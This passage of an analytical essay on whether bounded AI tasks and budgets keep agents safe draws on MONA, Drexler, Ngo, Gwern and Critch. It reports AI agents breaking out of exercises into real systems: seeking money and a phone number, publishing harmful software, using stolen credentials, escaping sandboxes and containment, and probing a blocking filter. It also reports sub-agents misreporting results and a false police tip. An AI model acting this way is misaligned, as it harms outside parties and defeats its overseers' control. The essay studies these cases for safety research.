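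R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

If the agent later chooses the most approved actions, the subtracted terms cancel all the approval it earns for them, leaving only the approval for its present action. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent trained one step at a time, so we can't tell from the type of training alone which agent is making long-term plans.

Ngo's other main objection was that the overseer's job is too hard. AlphaGo's developers only needed a rule for deciding who had won. To approve or reject each move, they would have had to understand Go better than the program did. Similarly, if an agent sends an email, developers using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, while an overseer has to predict whether the email will work.

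Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training would prevent manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book in detail, and the imagined propaganda might persuade the overseer to give that paragraph a higher score.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that short-sighted training probably wouldn't produce short-sighted thinking. He still defended the training because he thought mistakes in approval would be less dangerous than mistakes in rewards. For example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles for points, but a person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Similarly, an agent that tried to take over the world to collect more berries would lose approval as soon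 as it started. Ngo replied that anyone able to notice an unauthorized power grab could also penalize it with an ordinary reward. Shah expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they trained, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo thought that even such capable overseers would do much better if they could look at results.

The MONA experiments support part of each side's case. Both training methods used the same feedback, but only one led to cheating, so the choice of method can matter in practice even if a carefully constructed reward could make the two equivalent. The second loan experiment supports Ngo's warning that evaluating actions by their results brings back manipulation. This makes it harder for Shah's side to avoid losing performance.

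Neither experiment shows what goals the trained models had. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only stops reinforcement learning from encouraging multi-step schemes, and that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue such a scheme anyway. A language model that had picked up a long-term goal from its training text could keep that goal through MONA if it never lowered the approval the model's actions received.

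It is also unclear how much a short-sighted system can achieve. A commenter on evhub's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) asked whether any objective powerful enough to get much done in the world could really be short-sighted. MONA puts the far-sighted judgment in the overseer, so how much a MONA-trained system can achieve depends on how good an overseer people can provide.

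### How could anyone tell that a goal ends?

The two coding agents at the start of this section would get the same scores in training, so high scores aren't enough to tell them apart. A better test would make their goals conflict. The company could let the agent choose between making the page 10 milliseconds faster at five o'clock and 100 milliseconds faster from six onwards. An agent whose goal ends at five should choose the first. Carlsmith proposes experiments of this kind on systems that don't yet understand they are in training, using episodes of different lengths to see how far ahead their goals extend. He also wants developers to work out and test how long the episodes in their training really are.

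The same choice would be much weaker evidence about an agent that understood the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has a long-term goal, and that the test never flags an agent without one. If the test catches 90% of agents with long-term goals, passing it lowers the chance to about 2%. If most of these agents hide their goals and the test catches only 10% of them, passing it lowers the chance only to about 18%.

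Researchers can estimate this catch rate by training some agents to have long-term goals and checking whether colleagues who don't know which ones they are can find them. Carlsmith also suggests offering agents fake opportunities to escape, or giving them so many resources in a secure environment that openly pursuing their real goals would be better than waiting. But a capable system may recognize that an opportunity is fake, and offering a real one would be unsafe. Developers of such a system would also need evidence from inside the network about which future consequences affect its choices.

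## What have AI agents done with their budgets and limits?

Some AI agents have looked for money, accounts and other people's computers in order to finish a task with a definite end. This is evidence that such a task can still give an agent a use for more resources. Other agents have stopped with most of their budget unused, unlike the broom in Soares's example, which always has a use for another bucket of water.

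We can't tell what an agent is aiming for directly from whether it exceeds its limits or underspends its budget. It may exceed its limits because extra resources would help, because it has misunderstood what it is allowed to do, or because training rewarded similar shortcuts. It may underspend because it has done enough, or because it is a poor judge of its own work.

### A search for money and a phone number

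In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four began in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

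The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions, and by the 70th it had decided to publish harmful software in a public repository, expecting its target to install the software from there. It needed an email address to publish there and a phone number to register one. It tried to get money for the phone number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked.

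Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for threats. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour. The run ended at its time limit, while the model was preparing another package.

The money, the email account and the stolen login were all means of completing a task with a definite end. The model spent about a quarter of its actions looking for email accounts, phone numbers and money. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for even resources that took a long time to acquire to become useful. If the model worked at an even pace, it published the software at least seven hours into the run, and a much shorter time limit would have prevented that.

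Anthropic found no sign that the model was coordinating with other agents, hiding its actions or pursuing anything beyond the exercise. That fits both Drexler's view of what happens after a deadline and the arithmetic of quick acquisitions before one. But it doesn't prove that the model's goal ended with the exercise, because the run stopped before the model had found the flag.

### Did the model think the internet was fake?

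The model may simply have mistaken the internet for a simulation. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet that way, and its job was to break into simulated computers. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first report, in July, but changed its mind after further experiments.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action on their own. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

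The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, a rate similar to before. It stopped using the repository as a route only when told explicitly that the repository was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

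If the model had only been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour more than it did. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing the task. The replays are imperfect evidence because they began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and because the researchers had edited what the model saw.

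Another experiment tested a stated limit. The researchers inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how many turns the model took before the point they were testing.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. If the effect keeps fading, an instruction at the start of a run with 1,881 actions may do little by the end. A time limit that a separate program enforces doesn't weaken in this way.

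### Mistaken targets

The other incidents involved more ordinary mistakes. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

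An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped attacking when it realized its mistake, but in most replays it kept attacking, so its stopping may have been luck.

In the remaining incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. The people who designed the exercise are partly at fault, because an agent that can't reach its target by permitted means and can't hand the task back has few harmless options left.

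Time and compute limits ended at least two of these runs, but only after the models had broken into real systems. Mythos 5 ran out of time, and SecurityWeek reports that another of the four incidents ended only when the model had used up its compute budget.

### How often does this happen?

The four incidents came from seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate of one run in 69 million is almost useless as a measure of risk, because in most of the transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and few of those can have involved both a real connection and an order to attack something.

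The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 through a capture-the-flag exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of those runs, or 21%, and that its actions affected real people and organizations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports ten such runs out of 122 across seven models. That would leave only one in the other six models' 79 runs, so a single average for "AI agents" would be misleading.

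In the worst of these runs, the agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected it, and UK AISI found no evidence that the agent had harmed anyone. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tests as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The 21% therefore applies to one model on one kind of task with unusually weak safeguards.

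Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models in them. In one, the models could find the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, they had ordinary programming work that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox, the walled-off environment they ran in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action to find the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox |
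|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are high, but they come from scenarios in which an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every run of the first test that included a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use.

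Routine monitoring gives much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic's monitors found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Monitors can miss cases, and most responses involve no restriction to get round. Even so, the gap between this figure and the table shows that the result depends heavily on which runs are counted.

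### Getting round a restriction

Some agents have gone past a limit without breaking into anything important. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups a number of cases from testing and internal work into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
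- It got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It found a way past limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

The last two categories are the most relevant to budgets. An agent that gets paid data through a free route has avoided the price of a resource, and the data's owner loses the fee whatever the agent's reason. The agent may be treating the fee as an ordinary problem to solve. Programmers work around faulty tools every day, and a model that has learned from them may not distinguish a broken tool from a deliberate restriction.

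The form submissions are harder to explain as a search for resources. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description. The false tip brought the model no money, access or computing power. It looks more like the model filled in a form because it was there and misjudged when to stop.

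Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It didn't report how many runs the cases were drawn from, so they show that this behavior occurs but not how often.

OpenAI had a more serious containment failure. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's incident report describes an internal research model that found a gap in the network restrictions around its training environment on September 20. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. TechSpot also reports that a kill switch failed.

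The model clearly gained access that its developers had meant to deny it, which expanded what it could do. This could have several causes. The access might have helped with a task, or training might have previously rewarded the model for exploring its environment in this way. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may behave differently from released products.

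OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the containment. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Because the models were assigned to find such weaknesses, these results show what they can do, but not what they would do unprompted. Even so, a company can't count on an agent failing to find a way around a cap.

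Better-built limits seem to hold more often. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools, the company found no model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit various configuration errors, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Checking each action before an agent carries it out can also help. Anthropic tested a filter that does this on the Mythos 5 run and found that it would have blocked 66% of the actions. In a small number of replays, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the filter blocked again. The model was still looking for a way around the filter, which was hard to get past with repeated attempts because it checked each one.

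### Did training teach the shortcut?

An agent may break a limit out of habit, without first concluding that the extra resources are worth having. To test this, Anthropic built a simplified version of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that had involved OpenAI's models. The agent could complete its task only by stealing administrator access and then breaking into a simulated Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models did this, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs.

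The special version had the same kind of task and the same opportunity as the others, so the difference came from training. This supports the earlier point about amortized optimization: a run-time budget comes too late to stop an agent from learning a habit. The production models would also have reached the flag by attacking, but they didn't attack, so the incentive alone wasn't enough.

The evidence is less clear about where Mythos 5 got its habits. In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. But such behaviour became less common as training went on, whereas we would expect it to become more common if training had steadily rewarded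 it.

Anthropic had also deliberately made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without them. The version without them also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found that version more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake. A later version trained with a wider set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

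This suggests that teaching agents to report "I can't do this within the limits" is a fairly simple way to make bounded tasks safer, because it gives them an alternative to seeking more resources or access. The difficulty is teaching this without also teaching them to give up on tasks they could finish.

### Agents that stopped early

Giving up too soon is already a problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for experiments, a virtual machine and open access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

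| | Paper on AI personas | Paper on detecting changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $3,000 used | just over a third | about 40% |
| Reviewer's score, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

The agents could check their remaining money and time at any time, and the researchers had encouraged them to use what was left. But one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

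The agents stopped with money and time left to improve their papers, even though they had judged them not good enough in their own reviews. An agent that tried to make success as likely as possible would have kept working. The agents also didn't seek more money or time. At the original five-day deadline, they submitted drafts with a list of what they would do if they had longer, and the researchers then gave them an extra day.

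Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence went against them. The logs did contain two other safety problems, though neither was an attempt to gain resources. An agent had saved an access token in its project files, and sub-agents had invented or misreported results five times, which the main agent caught each time.

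These runs count against the idea that any capable agent with a difficult goal will grab whatever might help. They are weaker support for Drexler, because the agents failed with budget left unspent rather than doing the job well with less. Like Lin and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents judge time by human standards. An agent could reread and edit its paper hundreds of times in an afternoon but doesn't seem to account for this.

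The same problem appears in PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed amount of time to improve small language models. According to a leaderboard note quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, the testers had to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Unlike in the main runs, the set-up restarted this agent whenever it stopped early. Poor calibration explains both results better than a desire to save or to spend.

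Five runs, including two pilots, are too few to estimate how often agents underspend. Kirgis and colleagues also note that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

### Dividing a shared budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models divide a budget between tasks. It used 150 contests built from problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, with a single budget for all six. In one version, the model answered without tools and the budget was a number of tokens. In the other, an agent could run commands and the budget was a number of actions. Once the budget ran out, the software blocked further actions that counted against it, so agents had no simple way to exceed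 it.

The researchers first let each model work without a budget, then allowed it either 20% or 80% of what it had used. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times each. From these records they calculated the best way to split the contest budget in hindsight. If C is the average number of correct answers in the contest and O is the number expected from the best split, the share of the possible score that the model missed is

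(O − C)/O

Some of the results for agents with tools were:

| Model and subject | Budget | Correct answers (C) | Best split (O) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics | 20% | 4.46 | 4.46 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 20% | 2.60 | 4.90 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning | 20% | 1.80 | 4.92 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning | 80% | 4.72 | 5.24 | 10% |
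| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 80% | 0.80 | 4.32 | 81% |

The best split beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other, across six models, two versions, two budgets and three subjects. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the best split was chosen in hindsight, using success rates that no model could know in advance. With only five runs at each level, it also benefits from lucky runs.

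Other results don't depend on hindsight. In the version without tools, every model did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. With the smaller budget, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output that the researchers could attribute to a specific problem on the first one, compared with 16.7% under an even split. The models allocated output roughly according to the order in which the problems appeared.

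The agents with tools also tended to make different mistakes at different budgets. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that an agent missed but would have solved with the best split of its budget. With the smaller budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was spending too much on other problems. With the larger budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after making some progress.

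Wang and colleagues made agents try every problem once before returning to any of them. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 but lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. A company can therefore get more from a budget by telling an agent how to divide it, but a rule that helps in one case can hurt in another.

An agent may use too much of its budget just because it plans poorly, as may be true of the agents that Lamb and colleagues tested. But an agent that uses up its budget on the first of six tasks may badly need more for the other five, so poor planning can give it a reason to get more.

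### The same model on different tasks

Claude Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unspent in the research projects, but took severely harmful actions in 39% of Anthropic's simulated searches for a flag. The research agents had six days, a virtual machine and the open web, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the difference.

The tasks differed in how they could end. A research agent can always hand in a weak paper and call the project complete, but a capture-the-flag agent succeeds only by getting the flag, and in Anthropic's scenario it couldn't do that by permitted means. As the earlier arithmetic showed, an unreachable target can give an agent a strong reason to take resources. The auditor's efforts to provoke bad behaviour could also explain much of the gap, and so could the security setting, since attacking computers is part of the exercise.

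Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving one model the same research question twice, once accepting any paper and once requiring a score it can't reach on its budget. If the model looked for more money or computing power only in the second case, the unreachable score would be the likely cause. Until someone runs this test, a company shouldn't take an agent's thrift on work it can easily finish as a sign of how it will behave when it gets stuck.

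## Can many bounded services add up to an unbounded process?

Limits on each AI service don't necessarily limit what a group of services does over time. A company can end every task on schedule and start another a minute later, and the new task can build on what the last one left behind.

### A thousand tasks a day

Suppose a company that sells accounting software has a standing target to raise revenue by 5 per cent every month. It runs 1,000 AI services a day. Each gets one job, such as writing an advertisement or answering a customer, and one hour to do it. Each also has a bounded objective, so nothing that happens after its hour counts toward its score. Every morning an orchestrator, which could be an AI system or an ordinary program, compares revenue with the target and decides what the next 1,000 services will do.

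Some of the jobs add capacity, for example by finding cheaper servers or arranging a loan. Suppose each of these uses one task and lets the company run an extra 0.05 tasks a day from then on. The added capacity takes 20 days to make up for the task used, which is 480 times the one-hour limit on each service. If the company uses a fifth of its tasks this way, its capacity grows by 1 per cent a day. Although no task lasts longer than an hour, the company will be running about 1,350 tasks a day after a month and 37,800 after a year.

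Drexler's argument from goals doesn't rule out bounded services adding up to an unbounded process. He argues that a service gains nothing by acquiring resources that become useful only after its deadline. But when a company uses a service to arrange a loan, the company's instrumental subgoal is the service's entire task, and the service's score depends on getting the loan. Drexler acknowledges that people can ask for services that pursue the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

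### Where is the long-term goal?

No service in this company has a goal that lasts more than an hour. The company's long-term goal is in its revenue target. Changing that target changes what the company works toward, while replacing any of the 1,000 services, or even the language model behind all of them, has little effect.

How the orchestrator judges tasks matters just as much. If it counts only what a task brings in on the same day, a capacity task returns a twentieth of what it used, and the orchestrator will stop ordering them. If it counts the next 90 days, the same task returns 4.5 times what it used, and the orchestrator will order more. The time horizon of the whole process is therefore set in the orchestrator rather than in any service, and the setting might be one line in an ordinary program that nobody has thought to check for safety.

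The process also needs a memory. If the company deleted its records every night, the orchestrator couldn't connect a loan in March with higher sales in May. A service with a bounded objective has no reason of its own to leave notes for later services, but the company will want such notes and will probably reward services for writing them. Keeping a process alive between tasks may also use so little computation that a limit on computing hours would hardly affect it. Foster points out that an agent can be running, in the sense of keeping its state and waiting for a chance to act, without using any processor time.

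### Tasks that create more tasks

Let m be the average number of new tasks that each task leads to. If m is less than 1, one initial task leads on average to a total, including itself, of

1/(1 − m)

With m at 0.9, that is ten tasks, after which the work dies out. With m at 1.1, the number of tasks in each round keeps growing. After 50 rounds, or about two days of one-hour tasks, it is 117 times the starting number. The one-hour limit does not reduce m. A single budget shared by all the tasks would limit the total whatever the value of m.

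In his 2019 report, Drexler imagines services that build other services. A request that no existing service can handle goes to one that can train a new service for it, and if necessary to broader, more expensive research services. Services can also build these builders, so he calls the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". No service has to improve itself under this arrangement, but the arrangement doesn't limit what the company as a whole can learn to do, so someone who approved all its services in January might know little about the ones it was running in June.

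A limited task can also contain an unlimited process, like the subprocess that keeps trying to reduce the broom's memory use. In the talk published by MIRI, Soares warns that the safety of the top-level objective may not matter if developers can't tell whether a subprocess is behaving this way.

Switching off the main system might not help either. Soares imagines adding a suspend button to the broom that fills the cauldron. The broom could meet the technical definition of being suspended while another agent it had built kept fetching water.

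### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo argues that Drexler's model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He broadly agrees with Drexler that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do nearly everything.

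Ngo uses his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand a high-level idea and pass that understanding to another service that did the writing. He has no objection to an AI system with separate modules. But he thinks that if people have to specify or understand what each module does, the system will lose to one that learned its own internal organization. (If any useful computation counted as a service, he adds, so would each lobe of the human brain.)

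Some later findings support him. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents used up to six times as many tokens as a single agent for minimal gains in accuracy, and in which reasoning quickly got worse beyond three or four agents. But some of this token use is avoidable. The paper also cites a finding that up to 94.5 per cent of the tokens in debates between agents could be removed with hardly any effect on performance. Some industrial uses also look worthwhile. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) mentions a Siemens project at PepsiCo that reported 20 per cent higher throughput after agents helped to reorganize production. The same paper warns that agents can produce instability together even when each makes a sensible local choice.

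Developers can avoid the problem of weak services by using a highly capable general model for every part, but then they face the other half of the dilemma, because each part is powerful. Drexler accepts such designs, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that developers needn't choose between limiting what AI systems can do and relying on each one to be aligned, because a well-designed structure can produce trustworthy results from untrustworthy parts. His answer to Ngo therefore depends heavily on that structure.

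The orchestrator, which combines services for new tasks, is the hardest part to keep bounded. Ngo argues that it would need a broad understanding of the world, and that learning to carry out and monitor complex plans would probably require arbitrarily long training episodes. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the orchestrator could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree mainly about whether an orchestrator made of bounded services could compete with a unified one.

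The accounting company could divide its orchestrator this way, with one service forecasting revenue, another proposing tasks and a third assigning them, all starting afresh each morning. This would make scheming less likely, because any one AI system would be less likely to have learned a long-term goal. But if the forecasts still covered 90 days, the process as a whole would have the same horizon, and the company would order the same capacity tasks as before.

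Ngo also expects companies to merge their services into systems with goals such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and, according to Ngo, considers it more relevant than other threats.

### Many agents without a single will

Drexler argues that a system of rational agents need not act as one agent. There is no standard way to combine the values of many agents into a single score, and rational agents can end up with a result that all of them like less than some alternative. They can also compete for a task or criticize each other's proposals, which is often what a client wants. A client who doubts one service can consult its rival, but we overlook this option if we treat the two as a single agent.

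The services might still collude against the client. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this by using many services with different histories and conflicting assignments, any of which can expose the others. Limiting each service to a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones, also helps. Suppose a deceptive plan succeeds only if five critics all miss it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. The plan succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot. An orchestrator that uses copies of its own model as critics therefore loses much of the protection that Drexler describes.

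This is a strong reply to the claim that services will inevitably merge into one scheming agent. But the accounting company's capacity grows almost 38-fold in a year without such an agent, through services that don't collude or share a goal.

Drexler calls this kind of tendency a tropism, a term biologists use for growth such as a plant's bending toward light. He expects tropisms toward all the subgoals on Bostrom's list:

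- Self-preservation. People scrap software that disrupts its own operation and keep software that is useful.
- Goal-content integrity. Security services protect other programs from tampering, while still allowing people to upgrade or replace them.
- Cognitive enhancement and better technology. Competition encourages a huge number of separate research tasks, each of them bounded.
- Resource acquisition. AI systems usually gain resources by providing something valuable, though they can also do so through theft or fraud.

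The global economy already does all of these things. Drexler thinks it can be useful to view the economy as having a will, but that this doesn't make it an agent. He also considers it circular to argue that a system without a will would turn itself into a willful agent to gain power. But he doesn't rule out that dangerous agents could emerge by accident, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ones.

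### Who decides what the whole does?

Drexler's recent essays keep the division of roles from his open-agency model, in which different AI systems and people handle planning, choice, execution and review. He argues in *The Platform* that a bounded task can produce even a plan that would take decades and use vast resources, because the system that produces the plan doesn't have to carry it out. People would compare many such plans and discard most of them.

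In Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose among plans with advice from AI systems. The plan they choose includes arrangements for revising it, so changing direction is part of the work rather than a threat to it.

At the accounting company, this would move the long-term goal from the orchestrator's settings to a manager, who could explain it and change it. She couldn't review everything, because at two minutes per task, each day's 1,000 tasks would take 33 hours, and the 200 capacity tasks alone would take almost seven. But she could limit how much capacity the company adds each month and approve only the largest additions herself. Her limit would apply to the whole process, however many services took part.

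Separate critics can already catch ordinary mistakes. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports on 522 sessions with a working system that included AI critics. One critic caught errors in computer code in 337 sessions, and another caught errors in charts in seven. Criticism made the system take considerably longer when it had to try again, and some kinds of error still required a person. These results are about faulty work and don't show whether critics would catch excessive growth. For example, a critic that checks whether a loan application is correct would approve an error-free application for a loan the company shouldn't take.

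A commenter on Drexler's earlier essay objected that a system of perfectly ethical parts could still drift in a direction nobody wanted, as companies of good people sometimes do. The commenter also pointed out that the goals of corporations and ant colonies can be very hard to change. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler describes his division of roles as "risk reduction, not elimination".

### Is a tendency safer than a will?

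Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which automated companies destroy humanity, although no single person or AI system is responsible. In one, software that advises managers gradually replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other until they form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

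Critch then varies the story's details without changing its ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves, whereas in the original, companies stop using banks. He calls what happens in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because different people can lead the way and anyone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others. Critch chooses not to treat these processes as agents. Competition keeps the production web going by favouring whoever produces fastest.

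Limiting each part may achieve little. In a faster version of the story, automated factories each build five more factories a day until they run out of resources and shut down. Even if every factory lasted only one day, a single factory would lead to almost ten million after ten days.

The stories don't explain why companies that serve their shareholders would destroy the water those shareholders drink. Perhaps each company gains from its own water use but bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and each can earn an extra $1 million by using water in a way that does $5 million of damage, spread equally among all of them. A company that does this loses only $5,000 from its own damage, so it gains $995,000. But if all 1,000 do it, each loses $4 million overall. Every service could do its job properly, and every company could act for its owners, and still produce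 a result that none of the owners wanted.

People already deal with many problems of this kind through laws and agreements. In his stories, Critch assumes that governments can't keep up with automated companies, but he doesn't show how likely that is. Still, the stories show that a process can be unsafe even when no single will directs it.

Dividing the work among bounded services does remove some dangers. If the accounting company's manager shortens the orchestrator's forecasts from 90 days to one, no part of the process necessarily anticipates the change or tries to evade it, as an agent with a long-term goal might. But a process spread across many companies has no single system that people can retrain or switch off. The comparison with a plant is also less reassuring when the parts can plan. If a bank refuses the company a loan, the orchestrator can give a highly capable service an hour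 to find another lender.

Critch recommends working on both the agents and the process. Developers could give AI systems a strong preference against pushing people aside, while governments and companies reduced competitive pressure and found ways to cooperate. He also points out that some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial, such as the routines that help organizations run dangerous technology safely. Drexler's division of roles could work the same way if its budgets and reviews stayed in force when the company replaced the people and AI systems responsible for them.

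## Does commercial pressure loosen the limits?

Drexler's case for AI services assumes that companies will keep tasks bounded even when they could earn more by loosening the limits. His critics expect competition to wear the limits away. But a company can loosen them in several ways, with different effects. Suppose the company with the slow checkout page is pleased with its coding agent and wants more from it. It could give the agent:

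- longer tasks, such as rebuilding the whole website in a month
- a bigger budget, such as $5,000 of computing instead of $50
- wider permissions, such as the right to change the live site without asking
- an open-ended goal, such as keeping sales as high as possible from now on

A longer task gives an agent time to benefit from resources that are slow to acquire, a larger compute budget lets it consider more plans, and wider permissions make it easier to take the resources it finds. Only an open-ended goal gives it a reason to care about having power after its task is over.

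### From tools to agents

Much of the argument about competition concerns the difference between tool AI and agent AI. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent itself acts on the answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work the same way.

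Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in the market because people would rather be driven somewhere than given good directions. Having a person approve every action also slows the system down. If approval takes a share f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times faster, so the limit is a factor of two when approval takes half the time.

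The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose the coding agent takes 54 minutes to prepare a change and a colleague takes six minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval would save a tenth of the total time. If a new version of the agent works ten times as fast, it prepares the change in 5.4 minutes, and dropping the approval would save more than half of the total time.

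The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from the same effort, as a medical trial that stops once the answer is clear needs fewer patients. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so in principle it should never do worse. (This assumes that it has learned when not to act.)

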